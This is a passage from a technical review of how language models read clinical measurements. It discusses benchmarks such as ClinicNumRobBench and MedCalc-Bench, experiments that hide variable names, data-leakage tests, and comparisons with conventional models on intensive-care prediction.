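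### Medical models and the general models behind them

Six of the 17 models were small medical models, made by fine-tuning general-purpose models on medical material. On structured records, four of the six did worse at all four operations than the general models they started from. They should have done better if medical text improved a model's reading of measurements. The table shows the percentage correct at three of the operations, with the general model's score first.

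| General model → medical model | Arithmetic | Comparison | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini → MediPhi | 75.83 → 22.00 | 53.26 → 29.50 | 55.22 → 15.92 |
| Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma 4B | 79.17 → 71.33 | 63.45 → 1.56 | 41.79 → 15.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B → Meditron3 | 89.17 → 83.33 | 67.36 → 36.29 | 60.20 → 50.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Meditron3 | 60.83 → 43.33 | 18.36 → 2.35 | 15.92 → 15.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → UltraMedical | 60.83 → 66.67 | 18.36 → 27.23 | 15.92 → 31.34 |
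| Llama 3.1 8B → HuatuoGPT-o1 | 60.83 → 59.83 | 18.36 → 49.61 | 15.92 → 35.32 |

The researchers conclude that medical fine-tuning can weaken a model's numerical reasoning, though their scoring may make the loss look larger than it is. The loss may be because fine-tuning changes the same weights that support the model's other skills.

MedGemma's score of 1.56 per cent on comparison, or six correct answers out of 383, is especially suspicious because it is probably worse than guessing. A record of average length has room for roughly ten entries, so picking one of the times at random should be right about 10 per cent of the time. The same model retrieved 97.50 per cent of single values correctly, so it could locate values in the records. Only comparison questions required a date and time as the answer, in one exact format. A model that gave the lowest blood pressure instead of the time it occurred,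 or wrote the date differently, would have been marked wrong. Output format is therefore a plausible cause of the near-zero scores, though confirming this would require seeing MedGemma's answers.

Answer format is a weaker explanation for MediPhi's loss in arithmetic. The model got 94.58 per cent of retrieval questions right, so it could usually give a number in the required form. Some answers may have been marked wrong because of rounding, such as 64.67 where the test expected 64.7. But MediPhi scored only 21 per cent even on one-step calculations, and two of the four templates for these have whole-number answers, such as adding the upper and lower blood pressures. The results also label Phi-3.5-mini, but not MediPhi, as running in a reasoning mode. If the two models ran under different settings, fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference.

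UltraMedical and HuatuoGPT-o1 improved at comparison and counting. Their developers had trained them on worked reasoning as well as medical content, and the researchers suggest this combination may protect or improve numerical skill. But on note-style records, UltraMedical scored below Llama 3.1 at both, and HuatuoGPT-o1 led Llama 3.1 by only 2 points at comparison and 5 at counting.

Practice on calculations can also help. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical calculations using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The paper reports the best known results on two tests of medical calculation. Together, these findings suggest that numerical skill depends more on practice with numbers and reasoning than on the amount of medical text. The evidence that medical fine-tuning causes harm comes only from models with 4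 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be harmed less.

### Formulas applied to patient notes

ClinicNumRobBench uses short formulas and regular records. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a test of clinical scores, is harder because a model often has to find several facts in a long case description before calculating. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the current version has 20 questions for each of its 55 calculators. Some calculators add up points for risk factors, and others apply an equation. A numerical result from an equation counts as correct if it is within 5 per cent of the reference answer.

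Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that at least 27 per cent of the original reference answers in the test set were wrong or impossible to calculate from the description. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro calculate each answer five times without seeing the original. The benchmark's developers had used GPT-3.5 to match patients to calculators and GPT-4 to extract the values, and then ran code to compute the scores.

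One question asked for the albumin-corrected anion gap of a 58-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood. The anion gap is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate, here 136 − 101 − 5 = 30. The correction adds 2.5 for every gram per decilitre by which albumin, a blood protein, falls below 4. The patient's description gives no albumin value, but GPT-4 had mistaken his haemoglobin, 17.1, for albumin. The reference answer was therefore 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75, and a model that correctly declined to answer would have been marked wrong.

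Ye and colleagues also had physicians answer 50 of the questions where the old and new answers differed most. The physicians agreed with the new answers on 37 questions and with the original answers on 10. In February 2026, four leading models with web search and code scored between 62.5 and 69.4 per cent against the original answers, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones. The new scores may be slightly too high, because most of the new answers come from another language model with the same kinds of tools, and any mistakes it shares with the tested models would count as correct.

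Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 further errors in the official calculator code. One misspelling, "liver_diease", removed the points for liver disease from every affected patient's score on an index of chronic illness.

Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same version of the test. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Python when it launched health features in January 2026, and Krohn-Grimberghe lists the result as 61.3 per cent. Ye and colleagues infer that Anthropic probably used the original reference answers. A month later, the company reported 86.24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, also with Python, on a corrected version. Much of that 25-point rise probably comes from better reference answers.

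### Whether calculators and code remove the errors

If arithmetic is the main weakness, a calculator should fix most of a model's errors in medical calculations. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which GPT-5.5 looked up each formula and wrote a program for it, and a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B extracted the patient's values to put into the program. The system scored 86.73 per cent on the corrected test, compared with 69.46 per cent when the same Qwen model had to produce the final answer itself.

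The programs helped, but 146 answers were still wrong. In 80 of them, the model had extracted at least one value incorrectly. One such error was partly a failure of medical knowledge, which a calculator can't correct. The question asked for the HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in patients with chest pain. The patient was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but the model did not infer that he had high cholesterol. It counted two risk factors instead of three, so the program returned a score of 4 instead of 5.

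The other 66 errors occurred after correct extraction, usually because of faults in the programs or details such as rounding. One program searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer name contains the shorter one, the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and converted the dose to 4.89 mg of another steroid, dexamethasone, instead of 6.03 mg. It will make the same mistake for every patient on hydrocortisone, whereas a model doing its own arithmetic might make different mistakes each time.

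GPT-5.5 also needed help to write the programs. When it wrote them without looking up the formulas, they gave the expected answer 74.45 per cent of the time, even when given the correct patient values. Looking up the formulas and testing each program on eight solved examples raised this to 94.91 per cent. Some of the gain may come from learning the test's conventions, such as how to round a date, rather than from better medical knowledge.

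Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that GPT-5.2-Thinking could reach 94.7 to 97.4 per cent with the formula and tools, assuming it would solve every question that a weaker model had already solved. If the estimate is roughly right, a strong model can do most single calculations when told which formula to use.

A clinician may describe a problem without naming a formula. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) tests 23 models on 118 such requests, where a model has to choose the calculators and find the patient's values in a database. Even GPT-5 had difficulty with both, and models often did not use the available tools for the arithmetic.

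Some scores also depend on others. The LACE score, which estimates the risk of returning to hospital after discharge, includes a separate index of chronic illness as one of its four parts. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) criticises earlier calculator systems for assuming that each patient needs only one calculation. When one score feeds into another, an error in extracting data for the first would carry over into the second. Agents that analyse wearable data with code have a similar problem, since correct code still gives a wrong answer if it uses the wrong data.

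### Newer models and medical judgement

The newest model tested on ClinicNumRobBench is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. Tests of later models measure numerical skills together with other abilities. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test of reasoning over long, fragmented medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 41.7. These low scores show that even the best models struggle to combine information from many documents, but not how often they misread a number.

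*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing medical judgement. It applies 25 expert-written scenarios to 750 patient cases from MIMIC-IV. In each case, an AI agent has to find the relevant evidence, apply a clinical policy and give one of four verdicts. A mistake could come from a wrong number, a misunderstood policy or poor judgement about whether the evidence was sufficient.

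The made-up record shows why numerical and medical ability need separate tests. Suppose the patient received a new drug at 13:00. Their blood pressure was already low at 12:00, but a model that mistakenly puts the first low reading at 14:00 could blame the drug. More medical knowledge might make this false explanation more convincing. But a model that gets the time right still has to work out why the pressure fell. Bleeding, infection and dehydration could all produce these numbers, and choosing between them takes the patient's history, an examination and often further tests.

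## Experiments that hide the medical meaning of the numbers

A model may find the right numbers in a record and still predict the patient's outcome from statistical patterns alone. Researchers can test whether medical knowledge helps by giving the model the same measurements with and without their names and units. Hiding the names and units leaves the statistical patterns intact, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the model was using what the measurements mean.

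### Turning table rows into sentences

Many of these experiments build on *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022), which turned each row of a table into short sentences, such as "The age is 50. The glucose is 148", and then asked a language model a question, such as whether the person has diabetes. The main model, T0, had 11 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. With no solved examples, it reached an AUROC of 0.84 for predicting high income, 0.68 for diabetes and 0.54 for heart disease. The team suggests that T0 had learned less about medicine than about everyday topics, since none of its training tasks used medical data.

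To find out what T0 relied on, the team tested it on two altered versions of the tables. One gave only the values, without column names. The other shuffled the names, so that glucose might always appear as "age". Averaged over nine datasets, T0 did worse on both versions than on the original tables when it had few or no training examples. Fine-tuning on more rows closed the gap, and shuffled names made a difference only up to 16 examples. With enough rows, the model could learn that the second number in the list predicts diabetes, whatever its label. Knowledge from text therefore seems to act like a prior, with less influence as training examples increase.

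### Sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia

In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) ran a similar test with later models and three recent clinical datasets.

| What the model predicts | Patients | With the outcome | Facts per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days of arriving at an emergency department with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | 1,205 | 191 | 20 |
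| Spread of gastric cancer to the lymph nodes | 462 | 258 | 8 |
| Whether an acute leukaemia is the promyelocytic type, which can cause fatal bleeding within days | 584 | 72 | 10 |

The researchers tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 50 solved cases followed by one new patient. The test set had 400 patients, and they repeated each test with nine different sets of solved cases. For comparison, they trained five conventional models on the same cases: logistic regression, a random forest, LightGBM (a type of gradient-boosted tree), TabPFN and TabICL. The last two are neural networks already trained on large numbers of made-up tables, without any medical text.

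One of the solved cases is a 38-year-old woman with sepsis who died. Her creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, was 352 µmol/L. The table shows how this result would appear in each version of the prompt.

| Version | Creatinine result | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | Creatinine: 352 µmol/L | 0.78 to 0.94 with ten solved cases |
| No units | Creatinine: 352 | No change |
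| No units, shuffled names | Blood sodium: 352 | Lower for sepsis and leukaemia, only slightly lower for gastric cancer |
| No units, codes for names | C1: 352 | Lower for sepsis and leukaemia, only slightly lower for gastric cancer |
| No context | C1 is 2.14 | About the same as conventional models |

The last version also hides the normal scale of each measurement. The ten solved cases have an average creatinine of 147.2 and a standard deviation of 95.6, so 352 becomes (352 − 147.2)/95.6 = 2.14. This still shows that the result is high for the group, but not that it is several times the usual upper limit. The change is more misleading for albumin, which normally stays above about 35 g/L. Another patient's albumin of 29.9 is low, but it becomes 0.50, which is above average, because nine of the ten patients have low albumin. The prompt also no longer mentions sepsis, and the answers "dies"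 and "survives" become 1 and 0.

Given full context, the language models did about as well with 10 solved cases as the conventional models did with 50. For sepsis and gastric cancer, they beat all five conventional models by a statistically significant margin with 10 or 20 cases, and for leukaemia with 10. The language models lost this advantage without the context.

Most of the drop probably reflects the loss of useful knowledge rather than the unfamiliar format. Language models have seen few lists of coded, rescaled numbers, so the format might have contributed to the drop. But the conventional models had the same numbers without names and did no better than the language models without context, which suggests that the format did little harm.

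The comparison is a weaker test of conventional models. Only 16 per cent of the sepsis patients died, so a set of ten cases contains one or two deaths. A conventional model has to learn from these how 20 facts relate to dying. A doctor with so few cases would use a published severity score, which also contains medical knowledge. Capstick and colleagues' experiment on urinary infections showed that a simple linear model can benefit from such knowledge too. Bigan and Dufour provide good evidence that knowledge helps when data are scarce, but weaker evidence that a language model should make the prediction itself.

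The language models also seem to have learned little from the solved cases. When the researchers changed the cases in the prompt, the language models' AUROC varied 2 to 15 times less than that of the conventional models. A zero-shot test, with no solved cases in the prompt, would measure how much the cases added.

### Poorly calibrated probabilities

Bigan and Dufour took each patient's risk from the probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, far more extreme than the models' accuracy justified. A doctor could use them to decide whom to see first, but not to tell a patient their chance of dying.

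The researchers then corrected the probabilities using the solved cases. This made the language models' probability errors about as large as those of the best conventional models, which had received no such correction. One method, Platt scaling, moved nearly all the gastric cancer probabilities close to 50 per cent. This avoids large errors, but a doctor can't make decisions with a model that gives everyone about the same risk. Another method, beta calibration, gave more useful results, but they varied considerably with the choice of solved cases because the correction was based on only one or two deaths.

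Some models from 2026 have the same problem. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models from that year how likely each of 675 cancer trials was to finish as planned. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0 or 100 per cent for 85 per cent of the trials, and its errors were larger than if it had predicted the average completion rate for every trial. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash had smaller errors than that baseline, but they may have memorised some of the outcomes.

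### How far the result extends

Medical literature describes the three conditions well. Textbooks explain that failing kidneys and a low platelet count are bad signs in sepsis, that deeper stomach tumours spread more often, and that promyelocytic leukaemia often lowers fibrinogen, a clotting protein. The researchers hope to use language models for rare diseases, where patient data are scarcest, but text about these diseases is scarce too.

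GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024. Context may help newer models more if they know more medicine, or less if they are better at finding patterns in unnamed numbers. Bigan and Dufour are shareholders of TinyPred, a company that builds predictive models, so they had an interest in a positive result. They published example prompts for every version, which makes the experiment easier to repeat.

The prompts also made the data easy to read. Each value appeared once, with its full name and in the same position for every patient, so the experiment mainly tests inference. Its results may not apply to long hospital records or waveforms.

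### Why missing units did no harm

On ClinicNumRobBench, a small model counted less accurately when units were missing, probably because units help distinguish the vital signs. In the sepsis prompts, the word "creatinine" already identified the number, and the models given these prompts were much larger than that one.

Bigan and Dufour suggest that the models could infer the units from the range of values in the solved cases. This works only if all the patients' results use the same unit. Many American laboratories report creatinine in mg/dL, and 352 µmol/L is about 4.0 mg/dL. If one hospital recorded 4.0 mg/dL and another recorded a normal 88 µmol/L, a model that saw only the numbers could wrongly rate the patient with failing kidneys as the healthier one.

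Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, found that information about scales, units and answer codes matters when data come from different sources. They trained conventional models on one health survey and adapted them to another, and predictions improved when they used the surveys' documentation to match these details.

### Missing names and misleading names

Shuffling the names of measurements can make medical knowledge look more helpful than it is. For example, shuffling might label a value of 352 as blood sodium, a level impossible in a living person, and this may mislead a model that knows medicine. If the model's accuracy falls, some of the loss comes from false information rather than from the lack of true information. Sheem and colleagues argue that a test of whether knowledge helps should remove the names and keep everything else the same, for example by replacing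 the names with neutral codes.

They repeated the *TabLLM* experiment in this way. Averaged over the nine datasets, correct names raised the zero-shot AUROC by 0.112 compared with shuffled names and by 0.088 compared with neutral ones. The two comparisons differed more on individual datasets. On a set of German credit records, correct names scored 0.066 higher than shuffled names but no higher than neutral ones, so the whole difference came from shuffled names lowering performance. On a set of bank records, shuffled names scored higher than correct names, even though correct names scored 0.089 higher than neutral ones.

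The average benefit of correct names fell from 0.088 with no training examples to 0.007 with 512. The benefit also depended on which neutral codes the team gave the columns. The average stayed positive in all 24 versions the team tried, but for four of the nine datasets, correct names helped in some versions and hurt in others. Results from a single choice of codes are therefore weak evidence about any one dataset.

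The distinction may help to explain why Bigan and Dufour found that shuffled names did more harm than codes for sepsis, but less harm for leukaemia. They note that a particular shuffle can agree or conflict with a model's medical knowledge by chance. For example, swapping the names of two measurements that are both low in promyelocytic leukaemia does little harm.

Replacing names with codes does not hide everything either. The coded prompt still described a sepsis patient and kept the original values, so a model could guess that a number near 140 for every patient is sodium. The gastric cancer data were even easier to recognise, because tumour stages such as "T2" are recognisable without a variable name. This is probably why hiding the names had so little effect there.

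### Results on other medical datasets

Several other studies have hidden names in medical data. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, used a new dataset for telling whether a patient was in intensive or intermediate care. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, removed the names and task descriptions from datasets on breast cancer and glioma, a type of brain tumour.

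| Task | Model | Solved cases | Accuracy with meaning (%) | Accuracy without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of hospital care | GPT-3.5 | 20 | 67 | 56 |
| Level of hospital care | GPT-4 | 20 | 71 | 55 |
| Grade of glioma | DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 89.0 | 34.0 |
| Grade of glioma | Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 89.0 | 35.0 |
| Grade of glioma | Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 85.5 | 33.0 |
| Grade of glioma | Gemma 2 27B | 0 | 53.0 | 57.0 |
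| Breast cancer or not | DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 56.0 | 50.0 |
| Breast cancer or not | Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 56.9 | 49.1 |
| Breast cancer or not | Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Breast cancer or not | Gemma 2 27B | 0 | 55.2 | 52.6 |

The hospital care result agrees with Bigan and Dufour's, though the dataset is small and each accuracy has a standard error of 5 points.

The drop of more than 50 points on glioma exaggerates the benefit of names. There are only two grades, so the models' 33 to 35 per cent without names is much worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With no solved cases and no description, they couldn't have known which answer stood for which grade. Three of the models scored 35 to 39 points above guessing when given names, which is still a large benefit, but most of the columns record gene mutations rather than measurements. Textbooks describe a strong link between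 one of these mutations, in the gene IDH1, and lower-grade tumours.

Naming the measurements hardly helped with the breast cancer data, which contain blood results such as glucose and insulin. Of the 116 people in the dataset, 64 had cancer, so always answering "cancer" would score 55.2 per cent. Even with the names, no model did much better. These blood results have no well-known link to breast cancer strong enough to diagnose it, so the models had little knowledge to apply.

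Qiu and colleagues also had Qwen2.5 write rules for a diabetes dataset from the column names and descriptions, without seeing any patients' values. A program then used a few solved cases to arrange the rules. One published example produced a single rule that predicts diabetes if glucose is 125 or higher. With eight or more training examples, the method reached 77 per cent accuracy. The rule is close to the textbook limit of 126 mg/dL for a fasting test, but this dataset records glucose two hours after a sugary drink, where the limit for diabetes is 200. So a rule from text can work even if it comes from a different test.

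Language models can do some work with tables without knowing the medical meaning of the numbers. *From Residuals to Reasons* describes a system in which a language model repeatedly looks at a simple model's errors and proposes corrections. In a 2026 experiment, the system kept about half of its gain when the researchers removed the field's description, replaced the names with codes and switched to a small open model.

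### Whether a model has seen the data before

Names may also let a model recognise a dataset from its training, so a higher score with names could reflect memory of the answers as well as medical knowledge. Hiding the names removes this possible help. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) warns that nearly all the public datasets in the *TabLLM* study carry a high risk of such leakage.

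Bordt and colleagues developed four tests of whether a model has memorised a data file. In the first, they gave the model the first rows of the file and asked for the next ones. In the second, they gave it rows from a random place in the file and asked for the row that followed. In the third, they removed one distinctive value from a row and asked the model to restore it. In the fourth, they asked for only the first token of the next row. A model can't work out the exact results of an unknown patient, so consistent success shows that it has memorised at least part of the file.

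GPT-4 passed all four tests for memorisation on a widely used diabetes dataset but showed no sign of having memorised the new hospital care dataset. Changing digits slightly and making other format changes lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points on memorised datasets and had no clear effect on new ones. On the diabetes dataset, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 74 to 73 per cent when the digits changed. Removing the variable names and normal scales as well lowered it to 62 per cent. Exact recall of rows therefore seems to explain little of GPT-4's performance on that dataset, although the model could still have remembered more general patterns from the file.

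GPT-4o, which Bigan and Dufour used, can also recognise some medical data. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), it recovered the column names of a public heart disease dataset from a few sample rows.

A model may have seen rows that it cannot reproduce. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) hid some values in a row and asked models to pick them from five options. On a census dataset, six models reproduced none of the 250 rows requested, but five of them beat chance on the multiple-choice questions. The team found signs of leakage in four of eight public datasets. They found none in the diabetes dataset that GPT-4 had memorised, but they tested other, mostly smaller models. They stress that their method can detect leakage but cannot rule it out.

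Bigan and Dufour tried to avoid the problem by choosing datasets published after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training text ends. The cutoffs are October 2023 for GPT-4o and December 2023 for Llama. The sepsis data appeared in January 2024, only a month after Llama's cutoff. The leukaemia data appeared in May 2024 and the gastric cancer data in March 2025. But the version of GPT-4o they used is from August 2024, so its developers could have added newer material after the main training.

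A trial's outcome may also have been known before its results were published. Fezzi gave four models the design of each cancer trial without its title or registration number. The models returned the exact eight-digit registration number for 43 to 69 per cent of the trials, depending on the model, and did almost as well on trials whose results appeared in 2025 or later. The trials had been public for years before their results appeared, and nearly all had ended before the cutoffs of the two models checked. On 136 trials that the registry listed as finished or stopped only after GPT-5.5's cutoff, the models' AUROC was 0.57 to 0.72, compared with 0.72 to 0.90 on the original trials, though the newer trials may also have been harder to predict.

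A language model is much less likely to recognise an anonymous patient than a cancer trial, which has a public record and often news coverage. The drop that Fezzi found therefore does not suggest a similar loss for the sepsis data. Earlier papers could still have described the sepsis patients, who were treated before the dataset appeared. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, and the similar results on three datasets make leakage unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

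Answers can also leak through the input, and using data published later does not prevent this. The registry lists how many people a trial actually enrolled, which is usually low if the trial stopped early. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.755, while planned enrolment alone did no better than guessing. Clinical data can contain similar clues, such as a drug that doctors give only after making the diagnosis.

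### Giving a value a new meaning

A stricter test would change what a measurement means and check whether the model's interpretation changes to match. For example, a prompt could state that the normal range for potassium on a made-up test is 5.5 to 7.0 mmol/L, instead of the usual 3.5 to 5.0. A result of 5.8 would then be normal, and a model that labeled it high would be relying on the range it learned in training. Using the stated range also matters in practice, because the limits for some blood tests, such as troponin, depend on the manufacturer. Using an invented marker would be stricter still, because the model would have learned no range for it.

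Hegselmann and colleagues did something similar with numbers. They divided the range of each measurement into ten bands and swapped the bands in the same way for every person, so that a high glucose might always appear as a low one. With few or no training examples, this hurt performance more than shuffling the names. T0 seems to have applied the usual meaning of high and low until it had enough examples to learn the new one. But the prompt included no explanation of the swap, so the experiment could not test whether a model would follow a stated range.

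*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) changed the meaning of words instead. In one case, the researchers replaced the name of a treatment with "toaster" throughout a set of medical evidence, then examined the model's internal activity to see whether it treated the word as a medical term. After about six mentions, it consistently did. A few sentences can therefore override what a model has learned about a word, but to interpret an invented blood marker, the model would also have to compare each new result with the stated range.

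## Comparisons with models trained on patient records

Medical knowledge learned from text gives a model an advantage when only ten solved cases are available. Many hospitals, though, hold records of thousands of past patients. A conventional model trained on these records can learn which measurements tend to precede a death or a long stay, without any information about what the measurements mean. Comparing language models with these conventional models shows how much knowledge from text helps when patient data are plentiful.

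### Seven hospital outcomes

*ClinicalBench* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, tested how well general and medical language models predict death in hospital, length of stay and readmission. Conventional machine learning did better, regardless of the language model's size or how it was prompted or fine-tuned.

*REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 15 newer language models and seven outcomes, using intensive care records from MIMIC-IV, the Boston collection, and its predecessor, MIMIC-III. For each patient, the models received 115 vital signs and laboratory results, each reduced to its median over the first 24 hours, along with diagnoses, procedures, drugs and basic facts such as age. The language models received this information as a written narrative, with no solved cases. Six conventional models learned from 6,600 other patients.

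The table gives AUROCs on MIMIC-III for XGBoost, a type of gradient-boosted tree, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the language models at predicting death.

| Outcome | Patients with the outcome | XGBoost | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 27.0% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 13.6% | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| More than one stay in intensive care | 17.7% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
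| Sepsis | 46.9% | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Acute kidney injury | 55.0% | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Hospital stay over 14 days | 29.1% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 69.5% | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Claude came close to XGBoost only when predicting death. Medical text should help most with this outcome, since textbooks describe at length which results indicate that a patient is dangerously ill. XGBoost ran with its default settings, so tuning might have widened its lead.

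When predicting readmission, 13 of the 15 language models did worse than guessing. The definition of the outcome probably explains part of this, because Wang and colleagues seem to have kept patients who died in hospital and so could not be readmitted. A language model that rates the sickest patients as the most likely to return would rank many of those who died among the most likely to be readmitted. A conventional model can learn from past cases that signs of approaching death make readmission unlikely.

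The team then tried five prompting strategies on six of the language models: a direct question, step-by-step reasoning, self-checking, role-playing and in-context examples. In-context examples helped most often, and raised one Gemini model's AUROC for readmission by 0.077. A language model beat the conventional models only once, when a Gemini Flash model was asked a direct question about early intensive care. It scored 0.854 to their 0.847 on AUPRC, a measure that gives more weight to false alarms among the patients a model flags. Its AUROC on the same task was 0.65, compared with 0.73 for the best conventional model.

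Larger models gained surprisingly little. Qwen3 8B scored 0.81 on death and Qwen3 235B, with about 30 times as many parameters, scored 0.82.

### The same model before and after training on patients

*GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026) includes a comparison that helps explain the gap. It used MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days, and readmission within 30 days, this time leaving out admissions that ended in death. The trained models learned from about 25,000 admissions for the first two outcomes and 27,000 for the third.

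| Model | Death | Long stay | Readmission | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, zero-shot | 0.814 | 0.606 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, zero-shot with written reasoning | 0.549 | 0.536 | 0.505 | 0.530 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, zero-shot | 0.827 | 0.639 | 0.527 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, zero-shot with written reasoning | 0.678 | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.567 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned on written records | 0.941 | 0.841 | 0.776 | 0.853 |
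| LightGBM on counts of recorded events | 0.953 | 0.862 | 0.776 | 0.864 |
| GLoC-EHR | 0.956 | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.879 |

LightGBM received only the number of times each diagnosis, drug, procedure or type of result appeared in the record, yet it beat the zero-shot models by about 0.2. Comparing the two versions of Qwen that answered directly is more informative. Fine-tuning raised this small model's score from 0.646 to 0.853 with the records still written as text, so the model could evidently use such records after training on the outcomes of thousands of admissions. GLoC-EHR connects Qwen3 1.7B to an encoder trained on patient records, so its lead over LightGBM doesn't show what text alone can do.

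These records also gave laboratory results in words, such as "Lactate – high, above the reference range", so the language models rarely had to interpret raw measurements. The zero-shot models therefore failed mainly at weighting each finding correctly.

Written reasoning made the predictions worse, possibly because it hid differences in risk that AUROC depends on. In the earlier example, the patients with risks of 0.9 and 0.4 had the disease, those with 0.6 and 0.2 did not, and the AUROC was 0.75. If the model instead gives only a "yes" for risks above 0.5 and a "no" for the others, the patients at 0.9 and 0.6 are tied, as are those at 0.4 and 0.2. Each tied pair counts as half, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. Similarly, a model that has just written an argument for "yes" may give "yes" a probability close to 1, which hides differences in risk between patients.

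One stage in the development of GLoC-EHR fits this explanation. After the model had learned to imitate written rationales, 99.8 per cent of its answer probabilities were below 0.02 or above 0.98, and its AUROC was 0.658. Further training, which rewarded correct answers and evidence found in the record, reduced the share of extreme probabilities to 31 per cent and raised the AUROC to 0.866. That training also taught the model more about the outcomes, so the less extreme probabilities can't explain all of the improvement.

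When Shin and Kim asked Llama to list its evidence before answering, 94 per cent of the findings it listed matched something in the patient's record, but its predictions were little better than chance (AUROC 0.549). A doctor who checked the list against the record would see few invented findings, and could easily trust a poor prediction.

### Looking up a value and predicting an outcome

*ClinicNumRobBench* showed that strong models can find single values but often miscount. *EHRStruct* (Yang, Zhao and Shen, 2025) includes both tasks of that kind and medical predictions. It tested 20 language models on 11 tasks, with 100 questions per task from eICU, a database of real intensive care patients, and another 100 from Synthea, a program that simulates patients. The table gives Gemini 2.5's scores on eICU. The first seven are percentages of correct answers, and the last four are AUROCs multiplied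 by 100.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|
| List patients who meet conditions, such as women over 60 who died | 95 |
| The same with an upper limit, such as men under 90 | 84 |
| Count one patient's temperature readings | 95 |
| Average the temperatures | 47 |
| Add up the temperatures | 36 |
| Work out a change in weight | 97 |
| Add up the charges for a stay | 53 |
| Recognise a disease from numerical diagnosis codes | 53.2 |
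| Predict death in hospital | 61.1 |
| Predict which of ten diseases a patient has | 60.3 |
| Choose which of ten drugs a patient should receive | 62.1 |

Gemini was excellent at some data tasks and poor at others. Some questions were also unclear, such as the published example about charges, which has separate columns for cost and tax but no indication of whether the total should include tax.

Using code removed most of the errors on the data tasks. With EHRMaster, a system from the same team that can write and run a program for each question, Gemini 2.5 scored between 95 and 100 on every data task. It scored only 55 to 69 on the medical tasks. Better handling of the numbers therefore contributes little to a good prediction.

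The low medical scores partly reflect the design of the test. The models had to answer yes or no, which discards any ranking among patients given the same answer, as in the example of the four patients. Yang and colleagues' AUROC is therefore the average of the share of patients with the outcome whom the model correctly identifies and the share without it whom the model correctly rules out. The inputs were also limited. In the published example for predicting death, the model receives eight laboratory results but no age, diagnosis or blood pressure. The team tested no conventional model on the same questions, so the best achievable score is unknown.

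Four Qwen models have identical scores on all 11 tasks in both databases, which is almost certainly a copying error. With 100 patients split evenly between the two answers, a score has a standard error of about 5 points. Gemini's score of 61.1 on the death task is probably better than guessing, but its lead over a model that scored 57 could easily be chance.

Smaller tests are even less conclusive. Suppose a language model is right about 24 of 30 heart patients and a conventional model about 21. The language model scored 80 per cent against 70, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 90 per cent. If only six of the 30 patients had the outcome, one more or one fewer correct prediction among them would change the share of cases detected by 17 percentage points. A test of this size could show that a model is wrong most of the time, but not which of two reasonable models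 is better.

### Text knowledge combined with patient data

A language model can prepare the record for a conventional model, which then learns from patient outcomes and makes the prediction. This is closer to how priors from language models helped to predict urinary infections.

The simplest version uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a text-trained model produces to represent the meaning of a passage, with similar passages getting similar lists. Software writes each patient's record as text, the model turns the text into an embedding, and a logistic regression learns to predict the outcome from the embedding. Shin and Kim's version averaged an AUROC of 0.833 across the three outcomes, far above the zero-shot models but below the 0.864 that LightGBM reached with counts. Giving LightGBM both the counts and the embeddings lowered its score to 0.851. One likely reason is that the written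 records listed repeated events only once and stopped at 8,192 tokens, while the counts included every repetition.

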